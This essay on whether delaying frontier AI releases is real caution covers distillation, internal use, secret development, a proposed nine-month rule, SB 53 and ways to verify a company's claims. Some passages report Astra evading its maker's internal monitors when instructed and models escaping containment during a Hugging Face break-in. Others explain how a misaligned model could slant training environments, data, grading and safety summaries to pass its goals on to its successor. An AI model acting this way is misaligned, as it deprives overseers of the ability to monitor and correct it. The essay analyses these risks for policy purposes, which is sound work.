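Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. By November, the original delay had become a lasting division between vetted users and everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still limited the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations that month, while the public got Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards.

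### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had already told the US government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

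OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. The company had used the time to make the model refuse more hacking requests and to add monitoring that can stop an agent while a customer is using it. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders.

In tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would get at least one past the model about half the time (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). The actual protection is better, because an attacker also has to get past separate classifiers without losing the account.

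The delay did not solve every problem OpenAI found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to, and was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

### What a delay protects against

Delaying a model's release makes misuse harder for people who have no other way to get the same abilities. If another available model is just as good at hacking, an attacker can use that one. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier disputes the widespread belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic suggested.

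A delay also gives defenders time to fix their software and get users to install the fixes. Installation matters because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack for an already disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). With a model like that, attackers could exploit a known flaw long before most users had updated.

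Delaying a model's release does not prevent theft of its weights, stop it from misbehaving inside the company, or affect what other developers build and release.

### Distillation, and how a delay can lengthen a lead

Rivals need access to a model to distil it, so limiting release can prevent them from copying its abilities. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in countries it calls authoritarian. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

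In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much the alleged distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is a major factor, delaying release could lengthen a developer's lead.

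Suppose the leader continues at full pace but doesn't release its new model. If the follower would normally match that pace, but slows to 0.8 of it without the new model's answers to train on, the lead grows by 0.2 months each month. A three-month delay would extend a six-month lead to 6.6 months. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the real effect would probably be smaller, because the follower could still distil older models and those of other American companies.

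A developer may be able to get some of this benefit without delaying release. Fable's classifiers pass suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so rivals who trigger them get only the weaker model's answers. However, a rival can spread its questions over many accounts and make them look like ordinary work. Withholding the model is more reliable but requires the developer to give up more.

### What a delay costs

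The most obvious cost is lost revenue. If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 20 percent, a nine-week delay costs about 3.5 percent of a year's revenue. Customers who switch to a rival during the delay may not come back. Over time, lower revenue means fewer chips and slower progress, which could cancel out any lead gained from preventing distillation.

Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Fable's classifiers blocked some harmless requests and initially sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Axios reported that OpenAI admitted Astra's limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own vulnerabilities.

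A developer also learns less from a small group of partners than from the public. Rare failures may not appear until millions of people use a model, and trusted partners have little reason to attack its safeguards the way criminals would. Anthropic planned to use what it learned after Fable's launch to reduce false alarms, which it could not have done as well with only its Glasswing partners.

Finally, the developer has to choose who gets protected first. By June, Project Glasswing had invited about 200 organisations, though Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands to need the most advanced tools. The launch partners were mostly very large technology companies that already had strong security teams. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations, including many in power, water and healthcare. This made the selection fairer, but smaller organisations still had to wait.

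Access also became a diplomatic issue. The White House objected when Anthropic gave the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos, claiming that the company had ties to China, and Anthropic revoked the access. After the US government took Fable and Mythos offline in June, leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee their countries access to such models. If a company limits access to its models, governments may make some of its decisions for it.

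### The case for gradual release

Many people consider regular public releases a safety measure. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the harm it does should be small enough for people to notice and correct before the next one arrives. Ordinary users and attackers also reveal problems that the developer's tests missed. If a company keeps several generations secret and then releases the latest, the public has to adapt to a much larger jump in capability.

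Defenders need the models too. After the US government forced Fable offline, security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, urged the government to restore access, arguing that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Testing Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues that openness favours defenders.

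The argument works best when the damage from each release is small and reversible. The damage from many software flaws is, but a biological attack could kill many people before anyone learned from it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology. Even in software, people may adapt too slowly to be ready for the next model. Each release also gives followers a model to distil, which can bring the next dangerous model closer.

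A developer can also warn the public without giving everyone access. The announcement of Mythos Preview, for example, prompted many organisations outside the partnership to check their code with models already available. A developer can then widen access in stages, from partners to a restricted public version to a full release. The case for gradual release is a strong argument against keeping a model secret for a year, but a weak one against taking a few months to prepare.

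### When a delay is useful

A delay is useful when the developer names a task for it and finishes that task before release. "More safety work" is too vague, because a company can declare it finished whenever it wants to launch. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is a better example, because it answered a clear question before the company released the weights.

Repairing software can also be a good task, but Anthropic's experience shows how easily it becomes too large. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled to nearly 4,500. At the rate maintainers patched flaws between those dates, fixing the rest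 would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

These figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is because they include minor flaws and unchecked reports that may be wrong, and omit some repairs that maintainers did not announce. Schneier found the small number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. But security researchers normally keep unpatched flaws secret to protect users, and Anthropic publishes digital fingerprints of its findings so outsiders can check them later.

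The main shortage is of people to check and repair the flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But holding findings back is also risky. The security firm VulnCheck notes that the longer a report takes to reach the maintainers, the more likely someone else has already found the flaw. A developer that delays a release so that flaws can be repaired should therefore pay for engineers to repair them, as well as for the AI that finds them.

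It should also choose a task that people can finish, such as repairing every critical flaw found during a month of searching the main browsers and operating systems. Serious flaws that Mythos found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. Researchers then usually wait about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can update. Including the month of searching, the whole process would take about three months.

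Fable 5 came out after only nine weeks, but its classifiers kept blocking hacking requests, which gave defenders more time. By restricting abilities separately, a developer can release the rest of a model while work on its most dangerous abilities continues. Biology has no equivalent of a three-month software update, so lasting restrictions on biological abilities, with access for vetted researchers, make more sense than a delay.

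The time available depends on when someone else will release a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. A three-month repair programme fits within that period and leaves some time for repairs that take longer than planned.

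## Whether delaying release counts as caution while internal development continues

Suppose a developer finishes a model, decides it is too dangerous to release publicly, and uses it to help build the next one. The developer hasn't slowed down, so it hasn't spent any of its lead, though outsiders may see the delay as restraint. The lead may even grow. If the new model makes the developer's research 20% faster, and the follower slows to 80% of full pace because it can't copy the new model's answers, the lead grows by 0.4 months each month. A three-month delay would then turn a six-month lead into one of 7.2 months.

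A measure can lower risk without using up any lead, so delaying release can be cautious even if the developer keeps its whole lead. Whether it is cautious depends largely on what the developer would have done otherwise. Holding the model back makes misuse harder than releasing it at once would, but using it in house adds a danger if the developer would otherwise have left it switched off until people understood it better. People who disagree about delayed release are often comparing it with different alternatives.

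### The case for calling it caution

Delaying release prevents outsiders from misusing the model and gives defenders time to repair their software. The developer can also use its best model for safety work before anyone else has it, for example by having it monitor other agents or attack the company's own security.

How much this helps depends on how the developer divides the model's time. If the model doubles the speed of both safety research and capability research, the next model arrives in half the time with the same amount of safety work done. The company is no better prepared, and everyone outside it has half as long to prepare. To be better prepared, the developer has to give safety research more than its usual share of the new model's time. At Anthropic that share was about 6 percent of research compute in one week of July 2026, so without a deliberate change nearly all the benefit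 would have gone to other research.

Competition is another argument for continuing internal development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that withholds a dangerous model but keeps building avoids this, because it stays at the frontier and can study the most advanced systems. This argument is reasonable for a company that really is more careful than its rivals. But any developer can believe that about itself, and the argument doesn't include a point at which the company should stop building.

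### The case against

Testing a product before sale makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, as with cars, toys and medicines. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI is different because a company can endanger the public just by having a model or using it internally. Governments require laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before anyone uses the research, and METR wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

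Internal models also have unusually valuable access, because a developer's agents may work on the code and data that produce the next model, while customers' agents mostly work on customers' own files. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public shortly before June 2026. By that month, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its production codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

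A model with unwanted goals could pass them on to the next model in several ways. While building a training environment, it could leave in a flaw that rewards the behaviour it prefers. It could slant the training data it writes, or score the next model's answers higher when they resemble its own. It could also run the safety tests and write the summary that managers read before they approve the new model. All of this could happen without a release, and the model would not need a plan. For example, an agent that habitually overstates its results could pass on the habit by rewarding overstatement in its successor.

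The last of these routes is especially awkward because it affects the evidence people would use to discover the others. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research and development, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments.

These arguments show that internal use is dangerous, and the events of July 2026 support them, since OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a model it used only internally. But the arguments don't show that delaying release makes things worse, because a developer that released the model on the day it was ready would normally use it internally too. To show that delay makes things worse, the critics need an argument about secrecy.

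### Secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, makes that argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months because its leaders will fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use it to build something still more powerful.

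Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials would decide which warnings to act on. They would have to judge, for example, whether a model that seems well behaved is only pretending, and whether to retrain it at great expense so that they could read its reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is misaligned superhuman systems that the people in charge believe are aligned. If the systems were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

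Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also doubts that secrecy stops the people it is meant to stop. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Under Kokotajlo's remedy, a company whose models reached agreed scores would publish the best results of its internal models. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, but it would not publish the weights. It would also publish a safety case, a structured argument that its work is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He estimates that this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the arguments about them.

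One serious objection from commenters on the essay was that so much openness would show rivals which research directions work, help them raise money and give them more answers to distil. Another commenter replied that the harm depends on whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. The events of 2026 support this reply a little, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work while they were nearly level. Either company might still have slowed down more with a wider lead.

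The other objection concerned misuse, since companies have not given even academics access to models without safeguards. Supporters answered that a company could limit how much each researcher uses a model and have people audit a sample of the transcripts. That seems workable for 10,000 known researchers, though research on biological weapons would probably need stricter limits.

So far, companies have been more open than Kokotajlo feared. In 2025 he guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got access, though the capability may have appeared earlier in training. In August the company disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release. But both disclosures were voluntary, and a company would have much more to hide if its model could do most of its research.

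### Taking the threats one at a time

If staff will use the model either way, the only decision is whether the public gets it now or later. Withholding it clearly reduces misuse by customers, at least until someone else releases an equally capable model, but it doesn't reduce misuse by insiders, who often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public versions. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, no employee, including the chief executive, should be able to get around their company's internal rules on use. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow it alone.

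Delaying release also denies defenders access to the model. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own servers during the July break-in. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison considered the episode the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Giving vetted defenders early access solves part of this problem. For biological weapons, where defence is slow and an attack could be catastrophic, the benefits of withholding a model clearly outweigh the harms.

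Theft is different because the weights exist whether or not customers can use them. METR points out that a company can end customer misuse by taking a model offline, and staff misuse by stopping internal use, but it can't undo the training. The risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights. Keeping a model's existence secret gives a little protection, since a thief may not know what to look for, but an unreleased model is also more valuable to steal, because it would give the thief abilities that defenders have never seen. Withholding release therefore leaves the risk of theft about the same.

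Withholding a model also does little to prevent loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, because the model's most dangerous access is inside the company and a delay doesn't change that. A public release would create many more copies that might misbehave, but it would also reveal rare faults sooner and let outsiders investigate them. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. The risk rises if the developer treats the delay as a safety measure in itself and gives the model more internal work than it otherwise would. Using the time to test the model before letting it work on its successors lowers the risk.

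Delaying release while internal development continues makes concentration of power worse, slowly at first. If only one company has the best research tool, it can pull away from the others. For example, if the company doubles its pace of research by using its internal model while rivals continue at the old pace, a two-month lead grows to eight months after half a year. Releasing the model would shrink this advantage by letting rivals use the same tool.

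A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* thought competition would probably keep any one isolated developer from leaping ahead. This fits the American companies of 2026, which were at most a few months apart and swapped places within the year. The argument would be less reassuring if AI were doing most of the research, because the leader's advantage could then compound before others caught up. The danger is an unreleased model that is much better at AI research than anything rivals can buy.

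The remaining threat is that society will be unprepared. People adapt to what they know about. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which could be used to fool people who don't know that a program can produce a convincing photograph of anything, while people who do know can be suspicious of photographs. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), automated AI research could improve dangerous capabilities so quickly that governments fail to recognise new threats in weapons or hacking until it is too late to respond.

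The harm from delaying release comes mostly from secrecy, and a developer can withhold a model without keeping it secret, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An announcement gives governments and security teams most of what they need to start preparing, though it is a poor substitute for experience with the model, since few people change their habits because of a system card. If the developer discloses the model, a delay of a few months probably leaves society better prepared. A secret delay leaves society less prepared, because the next model may be nearly finished when people learn about the last one.

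Delaying a model's release reduces the risk from customers' use of it but does little about the risk the model poses while the developer uses it internally. To reduce that risk, the developer has to change how it uses the model.

### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule for all American frontier companies that would reverse the usual order. They could sell a new model to customers as soon as it was ready, but the model could not carry out or assist AI research until nine months after it finished training. Nine months is the group's best guess at a suitable wait.

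A company would then have good reason to release a new model, since it could earn money from the model but couldn't use it for research. The public would often have the model first, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap".

The dates for Mythos Preview show how large the change would be. Anthropic's staff got access on 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, on 9 June. If Mythos Preview finished training between 24 February and its launch on 7 April, the rule would have kept it out of AI research until some time between late November and early January. Customers, academics and hostile testers would then have had about six months to find faults in Fable 5, a similar model, before Mythos Preview wrote any training code.

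The rule would also delay when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would eventually use the model, but by then people would have studied it for longer and would have newer models to help check its work.

The delay slows research more when progress is fast. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a model nine months older makes it 1.4 times as fast. Switching to the older one reduces the pace by about 7 percent. If the figures later rise to 5 and 2.5, switching cuts the pace in half. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research dramatically should therefore expect the rule to do little harm, which might make it easier to pass. The AI Futures Project predicts that, compared with its 70/25 split of compute, the rule would allow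 faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. That pattern is better because extra time is more valuable later.

### What the rule would cost

At half pace, an American lead of six months would last a year against a Chinese follower at full pace. If the follower slowed to three-quarters pace because it had less to copy, the lead would last two years. If one company adopted the rule alone with a two-month lead over a domestic rival, its lead would last only four months.

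A less obvious drawback is that rivals could use the model for research before its maker could. Any foreign developer that got an account could have the newest American model write its training code, while the company that built it worked with last year's model. The company could try to block such requests, but Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June is discouraging. Anthropic announced that it would silently interfere with some answers about frontier AI development, which it estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It backed down after an outcry from researchers (Willison, 2026).

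An older model can also be more dangerous than its successor. The nine-month rule could have left OpenAI using GPT-5.6 Sol for its research while holding back Astra, which behaved much better in hacking tests. This may be uncommon, but a sensible version of the rule would let an auditor approve an exception.

Someone would also have to decide when a model has finished training. Developers keep adjusting their models, sometimes to repair a safety fault. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, staff would have a reason to leave faults unrepaired. If adjustments didn't count, a company could finish a basic version early and add most of its ability later through reinforcement learning. A limit on the compute used for later changes would help, but it would have to be low because a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

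Safety researchers need the newest models too. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat. It suggests that one way to keep some of them is to combine the rule with its minimum for published safety research and ban AI from doing safety research on any other compute. A company could then use its newest model for safety research only where it had to publish the results.

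Auditors would have to inspect what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn this with practice. An agent designing a training run would clearly count, but it would be harder to classify an agent repairing a database that both the research staff and the customer service team use. The group also considered capping models' capability instead of their age, which would avoid arguments about dates. But a cap that never rose would soon leave American researchers far behind foreign ones, so the group thinks it would be feasible domestically only if it started fairly high.

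Even with these problems, the rule addresses the right danger. A developer could voluntarily try a milder version. For two or three months, it would keep each new model away from its training code, training data and safety tests, but let staff use the model for everything else. This would use up much less of the developer's lead than a nine-month wait, and would still cover the period when people know least about the model.

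### Sharing the model with rivals

Others would let the developer use its new model immediately but require it to share access with rivals. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that once a company's staff use a model, researchers at rival companies must be able to use it too. In the essay's example, Anthropic leads in coding and Google DeepMind leads in science. At present, Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model and win in both fields. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine that model with its own scientific data and stay ahead in science. Each company would then gain less from automating AI research and might prefer to let someone else pay for it.

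The proposal would reduce the concentration of power more directly than the nine-month rule. It would also give rival safety teams, and possibly outside evaluators, access to unreleased models, and they might find faults that the developer missed.

The policy would do much less to prevent loss of control, because every leading company would be using the most powerful model for research from the first day. The essay concedes that the policy would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. Companies might also offer rivals a weakened version or charge absurd prices. They would still want better coding models because customers pay for them. Giving access only to outside evaluators would provide most of the safety benefit without speeding up rivals.

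Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a stricter arrangement in June 2026, in posts that Willison quoted. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard believes this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but the company in second place could use the top model to overtake its maker. The two would then swap roles and take turns advancing the frontier. Howard opposes slowing AI down and proposed this mainly as a test of sincerity. He argued that a company that wants others to slow down should make sure it can't use its own best model to speed up.

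### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains the most detailed American rules in force on internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

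SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A developer must publish its report on a new model, including its risk assessments, when it deploys the model, so it can use a model internally for months without publishing anything about that model.

Some duties apply before release. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in house. This includes saying why it believes the safeguards are adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

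The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. On the default schedule, staff could start using a model like Mythos Preview and the company could launch it before the next summary was due.

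Serious incidents have a shorter deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. But theft of the weights and loss of control count as serious incidents only if they lead to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. No injuries have been reported from the July break-in, so whether it qualified probably depends on whether the models' use of unauthorised channels counts as deception.

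SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage serious risks, without prescribing particular standards. The bill also forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments but considers transparency insufficient.

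New York's legislature had already approved a similar measure, the RAISE Act, when California passed its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's law.

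Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They send the EU's AI Office a full report on a model by the time they put it on the European market, so they may never have to send one for a model they keep inside the company.

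All three sets of rules would be more useful if a developer had to report on a model when its staff first used it extensively. The developer could send the report to a regulator in confidence and publish a short summary of what the model can do. This would barely reduce its lead, and the government would learn about a dangerous model while it could still influence how the developer used it.

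## What rivals can see of each measure

If rivals could tell that a developer was being careful, they might slow down too. Without help, they can see only product launches, published documents and leaks.

| Measure | What an outsider sees unaided | What could look the same | What proof would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying or limiting release | No launch, or a launch with restrictions | Software faults, a shortage of chips, a government order | Evidence of when the model was ready and how staff used it meanwhile |
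| Pausing training runs | Almost nothing, until later models arrive late | A failed run, or one that wasn't ready to start | Records of what all the company's chips did, and a search for undeclared chips |
| Moving compute and staff to alignment research | Papers, job adverts and the company's own figures | Product work under a safety label | Access to project records, and a judgement of each project's purpose |
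| Testing for longer | Reports that the company or its evaluators publish | Slow testing, or repeats of tests the model recognises | Outside evaluators who see the tests, the dates and the final decision |

### Late releases and halted runs

Outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model, but few know when it had planned to. The delay may not be the company's choice. In the summer of 2026, US officials forced OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). If nobody had announced the reason, the postponement would have looked like voluntary caution.

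Rivals know even less about the models a company keeps in house. In early December, Anthropic published data that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. A rival that judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated its lead.

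A halted training run is harder to see than a late release. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train in a single run, often far fewer. About 13,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, could do 10^26 in three months. If each chip and its cooling used two kilowatts, the run would draw 26 megawatts, less than 3 percent of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre, so outsiders could easily miss the drop in power use if it stopped.

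Power use might not drop, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments instead. A power meter inside the building might still reveal the change, but a monthly electricity total would not. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. Reinforcement learning looks more like customer traffic than pretraining does, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks.

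If a company delays a run before it begins, outsiders see no change. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. If the run takes about three months, and RL and testing follow, customers might get the model in the spring or summer of 2027. That would be six weeks later than originally planned, but outsiders never knew the original date, so they couldn't tell that the model was late. A rival willing to slow down in return would need to know about the delay in December.

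### Compute shares and testing

Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its compute. Even a complete record of its calculations might not show this, because an inspector would also need to know what the work was for. A requirement to publish safety research would let rivals read some of the results, but they would still have to trust the company's figure for the total compute used on that research.

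Staff moves leave a few more traces, such as new job titles and recruitment adverts. Papers are better evidence of what people are working on, but they often appear months after the work.

Limits on how staff use a model are just as hard to see. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could become longer. Staff can still use the model for other work during those two weeks, so someone checking the promise would have to read what employees and their agents asked the model to do.

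Rivals see a developer's testing mainly through reports, most of which the developer writes. Amodei acknowledged in September that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators can add the dates when they received a model and delivered their results. Without those dates, a reader can't distinguish a month of testing from a day of testing and a month of waiting.

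Rivals can also buy access to a released model and test it themselves. If they get past its safeguards in an hour, the developer probably didn't test them thoroughly. But rivals can do this only after release, and if the safeguards hold, they still can't tell how long the developer spent on them.

### Satellites, sensors and network taps

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months. An inspector would have to confirm that a developer's account of its known data centres is true, and also that it has no hidden ones. Their working paper proposes six layers of verification:

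- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. Using several would protect against the failure of any one. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but developers could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve.

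Satellite images are available now, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement. They can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which helps in searching for hidden data centres. They don't show what the chips inside are calculating, so they can't confirm a pause at a known site.

Power sensors inside a data centre would be more useful if inspectors combined them with spot checks. The developer would log its work and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would pick some short stretches of that work at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and check whether the results match. They would then use the power readings to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.

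The number of spot checks can be small. If 5 percent of the developer's records are false, 60 randomly chosen checks will include at least one false record about 95 percent of the time. But inspectors also have to recognise that the record is false, which is harder because chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same work. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would also need tamper-resistant sensors and a small computing cluster that both sides trust.

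A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the developer claims to be running. During pretraining, large groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while serving customers usually involves smaller groups and different traffic. A tap could therefore help show that a cluster was only running finished models, although RL would again be harder to recognise.

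Developers could add network taps to existing data centres, which makes the taps attractive for an agreement that has to start soon. The difficulties are making devices that both sides trust and confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only what the developer declared. The strongest versions also need new hardware next to the chips. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still listed network taps among the tools that needed rapid development for international agreements.

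### Software attestation

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce evidence of which program it is running. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. A paused developer could use this process, called attestation, to show that certain chips were running the approved program for serving customers.

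The signature doesn't show who the customers are or what other chips the developer owns. It is also only as trustworthy as the chip. Chinese inspectors might reasonably doubt a signature from an American chip, and vice versa. Baker and colleagues note that some chip security features are already common but that using them for verification still poses severe security challenges. Developers might have to replace their less secure chips.

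The AI Futures Project also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a company might prove that its confidential records add up to 25 percent for safety research. The proof would confirm the addition, but somebody would still have to check that the records were true and that the projects were really about safety.

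Among American companies, these tools would mainly have to withstand a company editing its software or records. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to physically tamper with chips in their own data centres. It expects auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough for domestic rules. An agreement with China would need much stronger technical checks, because a government could interfere with the hardware or build a secret data centre.

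### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can have several levels of access. At the lowest, it reads what the company publishes. Above that, it can send questions and run agreed tests. With employee-level access, it can use internal systems much as staff do, and read documents the company did not choose to show it. An embedded auditor also works in the building, and can notice what people are doing and ask follow-up questions.

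All of these arrangements are possible with today's technology. METR already has something close to employee-level access at Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. This was the only one of the three steps in his essay that Anthropic committed to, and the others were requests to the rest of the industry (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*). By the end of November, Amodei wanted American law to include employee-like access for embedded evaluators as a principle (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

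An embedded auditor could check all four measures. It could see whether a run had stopped, how the company was using its chips, what its tests had found and how staff were using an unreleased model. But rivals would learn only what the auditor was allowed to tell them. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary, so a company could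 still hire an auditor and give it very little access.

### What staff can tell evaluators

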